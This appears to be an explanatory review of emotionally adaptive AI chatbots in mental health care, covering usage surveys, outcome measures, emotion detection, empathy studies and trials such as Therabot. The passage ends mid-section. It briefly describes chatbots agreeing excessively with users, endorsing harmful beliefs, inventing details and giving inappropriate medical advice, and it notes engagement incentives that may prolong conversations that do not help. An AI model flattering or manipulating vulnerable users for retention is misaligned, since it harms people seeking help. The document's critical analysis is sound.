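# Emotionally adaptive AI in mental health care, its clinical benefits and the risk of manipulation for retention

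## The chatbots people use for mental health support and how their effects are measured

Emotionally adaptive chatbots infer how a user feels and change their wording, tone or next step accordingly. Programs that imitate a therapist date back to ELIZA in 1966, but large numbers of people have begun talking to software about grief, panic or loneliness only in the past few years. Researchers and clinicians disagree about the effects. A reply that fits a person's mood can keep them working at a treatment long enough to get better. It can also prolong a conversation that doesn't help them, and some companies earn more the longer that conversation lasts. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI in mental health care, reports short-term relief from anxiety and depression but also warns that these systems run on "market-driven rather than clinical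 logic".

### Three kinds of product

A purpose-built mental health chatbot delivers a psychological treatment or support programme. Woebot, the best-known early example, took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and test the thoughts behind a low mood. Its maker, Woebot Health, sold access to employers, insurers and health systems, and closed the app in mid-2025. These buyers have reason to renew when their members use the service and, ideally, when they recover. The maker therefore needs people to stay for the whole programme but gains little from someone who is still chatting a year after getting well. Makers more often worry that people will leave too soon. *Digital Mental Health Post COVID-19* (2026), a review from Griffith University in Australia, reports more than 10,000 digital mental health resources and lists low user retention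 among their persistent problems.

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot made for any task. One example is ChatGPT, which has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers who build on its models. The financial value of longer use to OpenAI depends on the source of income. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or five hundred, so the extra messages use computing power and bring in more money only if they make that person more likely to renew. On the free tier, each additional conversation gives OpenAI another chance to show an advertisement.

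OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $1 billion from ChatGPT advertising at the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. By early December its finance chief put the figure at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though that rate followed a Cyber Monday spike and had been $2 billion before the holidays. OpenAI selects advertisements in a separate system from the one that writes replies, although a language model interprets the chat to nominate candidates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This separation is relevant to whether advertisers can influence answers, but more conversations still make room for more advertisements.

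A companion app sells an ongoing relationship with an AI character. Replika is free to start with, and its maker, Luka, charges a subscription for a closer relationship and additional features. Users keep paying while they feel attached and stop when they drift away, whether from boredom or because their lives have become fuller. They pay the company directly, so no employer or insurer checks whether they are getting better.

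Writers classify the same products differently. *Digital Mental Health Post COVID-19* groups ChatGPT with Replika and Character.AI as companions, while Cavalera and colleagues list Replika with Woebot among the first generative therapy systems. These groupings matter because a trial of one product is only weak evidence about the others in its group. Cavalera and colleagues recommend avoiding labels such as "AI therapist", or at least defining them, so that users do not trust a self-help tool as they would a clinician.

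### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

The figure that circulated most in November 2026, that about a third of users turn to AI for emotional support, comes from a fairly small study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported the figure. The study sampled 584 adults in Israel who already used generative AI, according to Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site *Hayadan*. Of these, 29.3% had turned to it at least once for emotional support or help with coping. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%.

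The preprint *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* covers people's use of general-purpose assistants, which were not built for mental health support. Distress was the main predictor of using them for that purpose. People high in attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep emotional distance from others, were less likely to use AI this way even when their distress was high. Similarly, *Digital Mental Health Post COVID-19* cites a 2025 survey of US residents with ongoing mental health conditions, in which nearly half of respondents had used language models for psychological support in the past year.

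The share is smaller among the general public, which includes people who do not use AI. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, with larger shares among younger, Black, Hispanic and uninsured adults. The poll reached a nationally representative sample of 1,343 people in February and March 2026, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. "Information or advice" is a broad category that would include someone looking up the side effects of an antidepressant.

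Younger people use chatbots for mental health support more often, and the share who do is rising. In a nationally representative survey, 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults, or roughly 8 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice as of 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier (Click2Houston, *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults*, 2026). In a newer survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34.1% had sought such help at some point, and 27% had done so in the past month (reported by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, *Young People Increasingly Turn to AI Instead of Psychologists*, 2026). Among those who had used a chatbot for support, 58.4% cited its availability at any hour, 49.6% said they felt less judged than by people, and 35.9% cited the lower cost compared with therapy.

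Gallup's survey of November 2026 is by far the largest of these, but its questions were broader. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes online interviews with more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Neither figure measures mental health use, because the advice could be about homework or a haircut, and people may use a companion without being distressed. Most of those with an AI companion gave the relationship a middling rating, but ratings varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with a companion called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell which came first.

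Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of adult US internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam et al., 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June. More respondents thought chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support.

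### How researchers measure benefit

Most trials of these chatbots begin with a short questionnaire. The PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep, trouble concentrating and thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Clinicians usually read 5 to 9 as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven questions and a top score of 21. Both are quick and cheap, but they rely entirely on what people report about themselves. A high score on either is a reason for a proper assessment and does not amount to a diagnosis.

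A falling score does not show that a chatbot caused the fall, because people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would improve somewhat in the following weeks anyway. Comparing users with non-users doesn't establish cause either, since distress leads people to use chatbots. In the survey of 18-to-24-year-olds that 24 Kanal reported, recent users of chatbots for support had 2.29 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms, after statistical adjustment. That result could appear either because chatbots make people depressed or because depressed people turn to chatbots for support.

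Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the chatbot at random, so that the two groups start out similar in severity, age, motivation and other characteristics, including those nobody recorded. Any later difference larger than chance would produce must then come from what happened to the groups after assignment. In a trial with a waitlist control, the comparison group receives the treatment only after the trial ends. Because everyone eventually gets the treatment, recruitment is easier and researchers don't have to refuse help to people who came for it.

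The waitlist is also a lenient comparison. It accounts for recovery that would have happened anyway, but people on it know they are getting nothing yet, while people with the chatbot have attention, a daily routine and the hope that something will work, and that hope affects their answers to self-report questionnaires. Cavalera and colleagues make this point about two randomised trials of generative chatbots, one with 210 participants and one with 60. Neither staff nor participants were blind to who had the chatbot, and the control groups received a waitlist place or information only. Such a trial can show that a chatbot works better than waiting, but showing that it works better than a self-help book or a sympathetic phone call requires a control group that receives one of those. One trial in the same review, of 104 women with anxiety disorders living in conflict zones, used a much harder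 test, comparing a chatbot called Friend with three one-hour psychotherapy sessions a week.

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the effect size *d*. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

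Take an invented trial. Chance assigns 100 people to a chatbot and 100 to a waitlist, and both groups start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15. After eight weeks the chatbot group averages 10, with a standard deviation of 5, and the waitlist group averages 13, with a standard deviation of 6. With groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared values:

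√((5² + 6²) / 2) = √30.5 ≈ 5.5

The effect size is then

d = (13 − 10) / 5.5 ≈ 0.54

This is a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of the chatbot group did better than the average person on the waitlist.

The comparison with the waitlist group makes the effect in that calculation considerably smaller. The chatbot group improved by five points, but the waitlist group improved by two without a chatbot. A company that published only its own users' before-and-after scores could divide 5 by 5.5 and advertise an effect of 0.9.

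The value of *d* also depends on its denominator, the standard deviation. If the researchers had recruited only people of similar severity, the standard deviation might have been 4, and the same three-point difference would have produced a *d* of 0.75 even though the benefit was no greater. Sample size determines how far to trust the result. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.54 runs from about 0.26 to 0.82. With 60, it runs from roughly zero to just above 1, so the product could have almost no benefit or a large one.

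Averages also don't show how the benefit is distributed among patients. Clinicians commonly treat a change of about five points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful for an individual patient. A three-point difference between group averages might mean that everyone improved a little, or that half improved a lot and a few got worse. Readers can't tell which happened if a trial reports only averages. A trial of 60 people will also probably miss a serious harm that affects one user in a thousand.

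### How companies measure use

Engagement is how much people use a product, which companies measure in messages, minutes or sessions. ChatGPT's billion weekly users are an engagement figure that counts everyone who opened the product in a given week once, whether they wanted a recipe or help in a crisis. Retention is the share of users who are still active a given time after they started. Companies calculate it by tracking people who started on the same day. If 1,000 people install an app on a Monday and 120 of them open it thirty days later, its 30-day retention is 12%. Subscription businesses also track churn, the share of paying customers who cancel each month.

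Usage data are easy to collect because the server logs them for every user. A company can change the tone of its chatbot's replies for half its users and see within days whether they return more often. By contrast, tracking symptoms with the PHQ-9 requires users to answer nine questions repeatedly over several weeks. A company that doesn't deliberately measure symptoms will know very little about its users' health, even if it knows a great deal about their habits.

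Usage is a poor substitute for symptom measures, because people may keep using a chatbot or quit whether or not they recover. For example, a woman who used a chatbot's sleep and worry exercises for six weeks, saw her PHQ-9 score drop from 14 to 4 and deleted the app would be counted as a lost user. A man would count as a success if he wrote to the same chatbot every night for a year, even if his score stayed at 18. Human therapy generally aims for clients to improve and then leave. Cavalera and colleagues describe clients gradually depending less on the therapist as they learn to understand themselves. But people also quit apps because they find them dull or useless, so low retention isn't evidence of good care either.

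The limited survey data gives no reason to treat heavy use of generative AI as a sign of good mental health. HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent generative AI use linked increased depressive symptoms* summarises a survey of more than 20,000 US adults from April and May 2025, in which people who used generative AI at least daily had modestly higher PHQ-9 depression scores than people who did not use it. The survey covered AI use of every kind and was observational, so it cannot show that AI use caused the higher scores.

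Researchers who run trials have their own reasons to care about retention. A treatment cannot work on people who abandon it in the first week, and if those who feel no benefit drop out without filling in the final questionnaire, the average score of those who remain will make the chatbot look more effective than it is. Researchers usually guard against this by analysing all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped using the app, and estimating the missing scores.

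## How a chatbot reads a user's emotional state and adjusts its tone

ELIZA, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, detected almost nothing about how its users felt. Keywords in the user's sentence triggered rules that took the sentence apart, and other rules built a reply from the pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966). If someone typed "I am afraid of my exams", a rule could match "I am", keep the words after it, change "my" to "your" and put the result into a stock question: "How long have you been afraid of your exams?" The rule would treat "I am a plumber" the same way, because it didn't check whether the words described a feeling. A few words, such as "depressed" and "unhappy", did produce an expression of sympathy. When nothing matched, the program replied with phrases like "Please go on".

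Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA on a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects patients' words back to them, because this kept a conversation going without any knowledge of the world. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant the program as a platform for research into human-machine conversation and did not intend to invent a chatbot. People confided in it anyway, and his secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Because ELIZA did little more than rearrange its users' sentences, their reaction is a reason to be cautious about later studies in which people rate how well a chatbot understands.

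*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) divides therapy chatbots into three types. Rule-based systems follow scripts, generative systems use a language model to write new replies, and hybrids add machine learning to a script. Any of them can also work by voice.

### Scripted systems

Woebot launched in 2017 as a scripted system that relied mostly on users to report their emotions. It opened each conversation by asking what was going on and how the user felt, and the user gave their mood as a word or an emoji (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*). Woebot then followed a decision tree, in which each answer determined the next message. Users could tap a suggested answer or type their own, and at certain points software analysed the typed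 text to choose a branch.

Writers had prepared a reply for each mood. A user who reported loneliness got sympathy and the line "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes", while one who shared good news got "Yay, always good to hear that!" Someone who reported anxiety got an offer of help with whatever was causing it. The decision tree stayed the same for every participant throughout the study, so the chatbot adapted only through the choice of branch.

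Woebot Health (2024) later described a larger role for classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to assign text to one or more categories. The company says it uses them to identify the user's problem, mood and current activity, and to detect when the user has gone off script or used language that may signal danger. In its sample exchange, a user worries that their coworkers don't like them. Woebot classifies this as stress or anxiety plus a relationship problem and asks whether that sounds right, so the user can correct a mistake before the program picks an exercise.

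Clinicians can read every sentence of a scripted system before any patient does. Im and Woo describe this design as safe and consistent but less personalised. When a patient's message fits none of the categories, the system still has to follow one of its scripted branches.

### Language models

A language model can adjust its tone to a user's mood without a predefined list of moods. It generates its reply one word or part of a word at a time, basing each on the conversation so far, and its training text included many examples of how people write when they are upset and how others answer them. It can therefore respond to grief in a message that doesn't mention sadness, such as "I still set the table for two."

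In October 2023, Woebot Health compared this design with the older one by randomly assigning 160 adults to two weeks with either the scripted Woebot or a version in which OpenAI language models wrote some of the text (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, *Safety and User Experience*, 2025). Users said the scripted version described their problem correctly 178 times out of 258 (69%) and the generative version 286 out of 292 (98%). Yet both groups ended with the same average score for their bond with Woebot, 3.9, and nearly the same satisfaction. This suggests that people can warm to a chatbot that misreads them nearly a third of the time, although company employees ran the trial and it was too small to test differences between the groups.

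The generative version made a different kind of mistake when a user gave it little information. One user wrote only that they were feeling "hungover". The chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which assumed a fun night out, although the user might have been drinking alone.

Participants in that trial did not interact with the language model directly. One classifier blocked typed messages that showed signs of intent to harm, and another caught off-topic ones. The remaining messages went to the model with a short list of rules, and software checked its output for formatting errors and banned words before anyone saw it. General-purpose assistants also have safety filters, but the model writes the whole conversation and has no clinician-designed course of exercises to follow.

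### What sets a language model's tone

A newly trained language model can imitate a drill sergeant as readily as a nurse. Developers give it a default tone through preference training. In a common version, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the second model rates highly. If people tend to pick replies that open with sympathy, the chatbot will open that way more often. Campellone and colleagues point out that models trained this way usually try to give helpful, direct answers. Direct answers suit someone planning a trip, but a patient may get advice when a therapist would have helped them work something out for themselves. Extra training for warmth can also make a model less accurate.

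The company running the product adds a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt might specify short replies, a calm tone and a question before any advice. Woebot's prompts ruled out diagnosis, medical advice and offensive language, even when the model was repeating the user's own words. Models usually follow such instructions but sometimes don't, so it makes sense to check their output too, as Woebot Health did. Researchers can also shift a model's tone with steering vectors, which alter its internal activity while it generates text.

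A model by itself retains nothing between conversations. Products create memory by saving notes or old conversations and adding the relevant parts to the text that the model receives. Woebot's programme for postpartum depression tracked moods, chosen topics and previous conversations, and used this record to select replies and exercises. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Anatomy of a Woebot* calls the record "clinical memory". In a general-purpose assistant, a saved note that a user panicked before last year's exams could lead to a gentler reply this year. It could also lead the assistant to treat a plain question about revision timetables as a sign of distress.

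Users can change the tone themselves through persona settings. Some assistants offer several personalities, and companion apps may let users write a character with its own history and way of speaking. The product typically adds these choices to the model's text instructions. *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* describes an earlier experiment in which a chatbot led five-minute therapy sessions while researchers varied its identity, behaviour and personality to learn what participants preferred. People's preferences may not match what helps them, and they can also change with circumstances. For example, a student who picks a sarcastic persona for fun may still have it months later, after failing an exam.

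### Voice systems

A voice system can measure things that a transcript leaves out, such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and the length of pauses, and compare them with recordings that people have labelled by emotion. Fear and anger tend to raise pitch and quicken speech, while sadness tends to do the opposite. These measurements separate agitated speech from subdued speech fairly well. They are worse at telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, because excited and frightened voices sound a lot alike. A cold, a poor microphone or a person's usual way of talking can also cause errors.

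Many talking chatbots don't use the sound of a user's voice to detect emotion. They convert speech to text, pass the text to a language model and read the answer aloud, so a sob is lost in transcription. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 studies, includes a study of one such chatbot at an outpatient reception. Other systems run a separate emotion classifier on the audio and pass its estimate to the language model as a note, such as "speaker sounds tense". Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, can take in audio and generate speech directly, so the user's pitch and pace can affect both the wording of a reply and its delivery. Whether this makes them seem more empathic than a human clinician is an open question. In all the comparisons in the review, raters judged empathy from text, including the outpatient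 study, where they read transcripts.

### A student who has failed an exam

Suppose a student writes late at night: "I failed my anatomy resit. I'm too stupid for this course and there's no point any more." The student describes an event and a belief about its cause but doesn't name a feeling. "There's no point any more" could refer to the course or to staying alive.

ELIZA's rule for "I am" could have answered, "How long have you been too stupid for this course?"

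A scripted system like Woebot would first ask for a mood, and the student might tap "sad". Its classifier would probably file the message under problems at school and low mood, and it would reply with something like, "I'm sorry, that sounds tough. It sounds like you're dealing with a school problem and feeling down. Is that right?" If the student agreed, the program would start an exercise on negative thoughts. It would handle the resit like any other school problem, although a second failure may cost the student their place. It might well miss the closing "no point any more" too. In the 2023 trial, the labelling instructions for Woebot's safety classifier covered clear intent to harm oneself or others and references to recent action, and the phrase fits neither description.

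A language model can use more of the message. It can connect "resit" with an earlier failure and "too stupid" with shame, and it can ask about the ambiguity: "I'm so sorry. Failing a resit is a heavy blow. When you say there's no point any more, do you mean the course, or are you thinking about ending your life?" But it may instead leave out the question and offer five revision tips. It may also add a detail the student never gave, as in the hangover example, and write "after all the work you put in" to someone who hardly opened the textbook and is ashamed of that.

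If the student says the same words aloud, a voice system may detect slow, quiet speech with long pauses. It could then give the language model's reply in a softer voice and leave more time for an answer. However, the student may be speaking quietly because a flatmate is asleep. A student in serious danger may also sound calm, so a developer would be unwise to let a calm voice outweigh alarming words.

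### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing a belief

A chatbot can acknowledge the student's feeling by telling them that it makes sense after what happened, without endorsing the belief that they are too stupid for the course. The distress is real whether or not the belief is true, so the reply can leave the belief open. The chatbot can also help the student regulate the feeling, reducing it enough that they can sleep, think or ask for help, perhaps with slow breathing or by re-examining the thought that keeps it going.

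A chatbot can sound kind while endorsing a student's harmful belief. "It's so hard when you realise you're not cut out for something" does this, because "realise" implies that the belief is true. A better reply would be "That's a painful result. After a night like this, 'I'm too stupid' can feel like a plain fact." This treats the belief as a thought, without agreeing or arguing with it. The chatbot could then suggest a minute of slow breathing before looking at what the thought is based on. Flat contradiction ("You're not stupid, you're brilliant!") is less convincing than it seems, since the chatbot has no evidence of the student's ability, and the student knows that.

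CBT has a standard exercise for the belief itself, called "catch it, check it, change it". *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?* used it in 2023 to test ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. The student first notices that the thought may be distorted. They then check whether it is helpful and whether it fits a known distortion, such as judging their whole self by one event. Finally, they look for a fairer version, perhaps "I've failed this exam twice and I need to find out why". The student may still find that they would be happier on another course, but that decision is better made in a calmer week.

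Researchers who study the language of empathy also separate these moves, though the boundary can blur. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts supportive language into ten "tactics", including validating a person's feelings, paraphrasing, and reappraisal, which means helping someone change a belief. One of its examples of validation is "You're not overreacting". That sentence acknowledges a feeling but also judges that the situation warrants it, which a chatbot that has read only one side of a quarrel cannot know. The difference matters most when a user's belief is a delusion. A chatbot can tell a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him that he must be frightened, without confirming that anyone is spying.

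### How people rate a chatbot's empathy

In most studies, people who read replies without knowing who wrote them rate the chatbot's as more empathic. AI scored higher than health professionals in 13 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, and the two exceptions both concerned dermatology. Pooling 13 of the 15 studies gave a standardised difference of 0.87, a large effect equal to roughly two points out of ten. The pooled studies all used ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, which are now several generations old.

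This finding has limited relevance to therapy. The people who rated empathy in the 15 studies had not asked the original questions, so the scores reflect how empathetic a reply seems to an onlooker. Fourteen studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question, and only one of the 15 compared the chatbot with licensed mental health professionals. Results also varied so much between studies that the average of 0.87 is a poor guide to any particular setting.

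In the most famous of these studies, published in 2023 by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. Quartz (2026) attributes the chatbot's advantage to length. The median answer was 211 words from the chatbot and 52 from the physicians, who were replying to strangers between other duties. Length probably helped, but it can't explain the whole pattern. In the first of two studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues, people with a psychology background wrote 234 words on average and Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote 147, yet raters scored Llama's replies higher for empathy, at 4.14 against 3.71.

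Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a formula that people like. Across two studies, they analysed 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. In the first study, about 90% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones paraphrased the message and validated the feeling before moving on to advice or information. The models rarely asked questions in that study, with between 1% and 11% of replies containing one, depending on the model. Each model wrote a single reply to a Reddit post, and it might ask more in a live conversation. But a chatbot that gave the failed student this kind of reply would not find out what "no point any more" meant. The formula may also become tiresome by the twentieth message, which can't be measured by rating single replies.

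People have difficulty telling a chatbot's replies from a therapist's, even when they try. In a study of couples therapy with 830 participants, people correctly identified therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT passes Turing test for psychotherapy, study says*. They also rated ChatGPT's replies higher for empathy. However, Gueorguieva and colleagues note from earlier research that people find a reply less empathic when they are told that AI wrote it. Users of mental health apps normally know that AI writes the replies, so blind ratings probably overstate how much empathy they perceive.

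### A chatbot on a therapist's rating scale

Therapy requires more than one good reply, and a 2026 study scored whole sessions. Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress, such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations, one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second language model monitored the elapsed time and the conversation, and steered the chatbot from building rapport to defining the problem, then to an intervention and a polite ending (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to assess human therapists. According to *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), the scale has 11 items, each worth 0 to 6 points. The items cover both general skills, such as warmth and understanding,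 and CBT techniques.

The chatbot scored at least 40 out of 66, the conventional threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Herbener told Dolan that the variation between sessions surprised the team. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across earlier studies. It did better than the therapists on general skills, including empathy and validation of feelings, but worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them towards their own discoveries and adapting the method to the individual. With the student who failed anatomy, such a chatbot might respond warmly and start a sensible exercise on negative thoughts, but miss that the belief behind the distress is more about a parent's approval than about anatomy.

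The comparison with humans depends heavily on which human studies are included. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener and colleagues, reports in its abstract that the chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below therapists overall. The gap was 0.08 against the six high-quality studies, which was not statistically significant, and the chatbot scored 0.52 higher than therapists in the five medium-quality studies. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come largely from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest, where lenient scoring could explain it as easily as skill could.

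The raters also knew they were scoring a chatbot, and they rated text with a scale designed for audio and video. Herbener added that the scale may not register excessive agreement with the client, although the ability to challenge a client's beliefs is often considered important for change. A chatbot that agreed too much could therefore still gain points for warmth.

Other evidence on the same kind of scale is limited. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) reported a study in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees preferred a human therapist's CBT to a chatbot's, but they compared only one transcript of each. *TherapyGym* (2026) tested eight language models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, on ten patient files, with another model playing the patient and a third scoring the result. The models did best on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, where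 Gemini scored 0.95 and 0.92. All of them did poorly at setting an agenda and assigning homework, but each conversation lasted only five exchanges, which left very little time for either.

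## The case for clinical use and what the trials show

The case for therapy chatbots starts from a shortage of care. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in high-income countries. Among people with depression, 23% in high-income countries and 8% in low and lower-middle-income countries get care that meets a minimum research standard. Waits for mental health services average more than three months. The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist quoted in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. A therapist who sees 25 patients a week and gives each 12 weekly sessions can treat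 about 100 people a year, so treating all 1,600 once would take about 16 years.

An estimated 58% of people with clinical-level problems never seek professional help, so adding more therapists would not reach everyone. According to Kuta and colleagues, the reasons include not thinking they need treatment, wanting to handle the problem themselves and feeling too busy. Using a chatbot takes less effort than attending an appointment, and people may also find it easier to confide in one. People who believe they are talking to a computer are more willing to show sadness, and less afraid of judgement, than people who believe a human is operating it.

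Proponents also argue that tone matters to the therapeutic alliance, the bond and agreement on goals between a patient and whoever delivers the therapy. Most therapy exercises are dull or unpleasant, and they only work if the patient does them. A patient who feels understood is more likely to come back the next day and admit to having skipped the homework. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist who works with Jacobson at Dartmouth, and his colleagues therefore want chatbots to combine proven techniques with what they call "nonspecific factors", according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). These factors, such as empathy and trust, are common to all schools of therapy. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that the Dartmouth team considers them difficult or impossible to reproduce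 without generative AI.

Few of these researchers want to replace therapists. Jacobson says nothing replaces in-person care. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz describes a patient who leaves a session with an exposure exercise, such as riding a lift they have avoided for years, and a chatbot to guide them through it. Limbic Care already supports patients between group therapy sessions in England's National Health Service.

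### Woebot in 2017

The first well-known trial, in 2017, was much more modest. Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US students to two weeks with either the scripted Woebot or an e-book. Im and Woo report that depression fell further in the Woebot group, with an effect size of 0.44, but anxiety did not. Alison Darcy, a co-author, had founded the company that made Woebot. A two-week trial of students could show that the idea deserved more research, but it provided little evidence about patients with serious depression.

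### The Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Heinz and Jacobson's team recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. Dartmouth's announcement describes them as diagnosed, but Psychiatric News reports that they rated their own symptoms.

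Therabot is a language model trained further on therapy dialogues that experts wrote for the purpose. Developing it took more than 100,000 hours of human work, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Depending on what a user writes, Therabot may express empathy, validate a feeling, suggest an exercise or ask for more detail. If it detects suicidal thoughts, it shows a button that calls 911 or a crisis line.

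In a trial of Therabot, 106 people were randomly assigned to use the app and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted the Therabot group every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. The waitlist group got access after week eight.

| Condition (people who had it) | Questionnaire | Result at 4 weeks | Result at 8 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression (142) | PHQ-9, 0 to 27 | Down 6.13 points with Therabot, 2.63 on the waitlist | Down 7.93 points with Therabot, 4.22 on the waitlist |
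| Generalised anxiety (116) | GAD-Q-IV | d = 0.84 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Eating disorder risk (89) | Weight Concerns Scale, 0 to 100 | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Most of these effects are large by conventional standards, but the intervals are wide. The true effect on eating disorder risk at eight weeks could be anything from negligible to very large.

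Im and Woo list an effect size of about 0.85 for depression. Dividing the 3.5-point difference between the groups at four weeks by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6.1, gives a smaller effect of 0.58. The published figure probably comes from a statistical model with a smaller denominator. The difference in points is easier to interpret. It is smaller than the five-point change that clinicians look for in an individual patient, but slightly larger than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues use as the smallest difference that matters.

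Dartmouth's announcement led with the fall in symptoms in the Therabot group alone, which was 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. If the group's 7.93-point fall in depression score was 51% of its starting score, participants with depression began at about 15.5. Assuming the waitlist group began at a similar level, its score fell by 27% without any chatbot, so slightly more than half of the reported improvement in depression would probably have happened anyway.

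Participants rated their alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, on a questionnaire whose short form scores each item from 1 to 5. Heinz and colleagues call this comparable to ratings from patients in ordinary outpatient therapy. But those patients were in other studies and may have judged their bond with a therapist by different standards. Jacobson was surprised that people treated the software almost like a friend. They often started conversations themselves and used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night.

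The average participant sent 260 messages on 24 days and spent a little over six hours with Therabot, which Dartmouth equates to about eight therapy sessions. Use ranged from a single message to 1,557. Seven of the 210 participants dropped out over eight weeks, a very low number for an app trial.

Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That makes 28 contacts for 106 people. At that rate, a service with a million users would need about 264,000 contacts over a similar period, and staff would have to read all the conversations to know which users to contact. This weakens the argument from scarcity, because the treatment that worked was Therabot together with a trained team. Heinz himself says that no generative AI agent is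 ready to work autonomously in mental health.

### A therapy chatbot compared with ChatGPT

Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control, where the comparison group also gets something plausible to do. Kuta and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind between November 2024 and early 2025. They compared ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused brief therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. This therapy spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps the person find a small next step. The participants were adults from English-speaking countries who were not in psychiatric treatment.

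The 44 people in the ChatMind group were told to complete three structured sessions a week for three weeks. The 60 in the ChatGPT group were told to talk to it just as often, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. ChatGPT ran mostly on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The other 43 people only filled in questionnaires.

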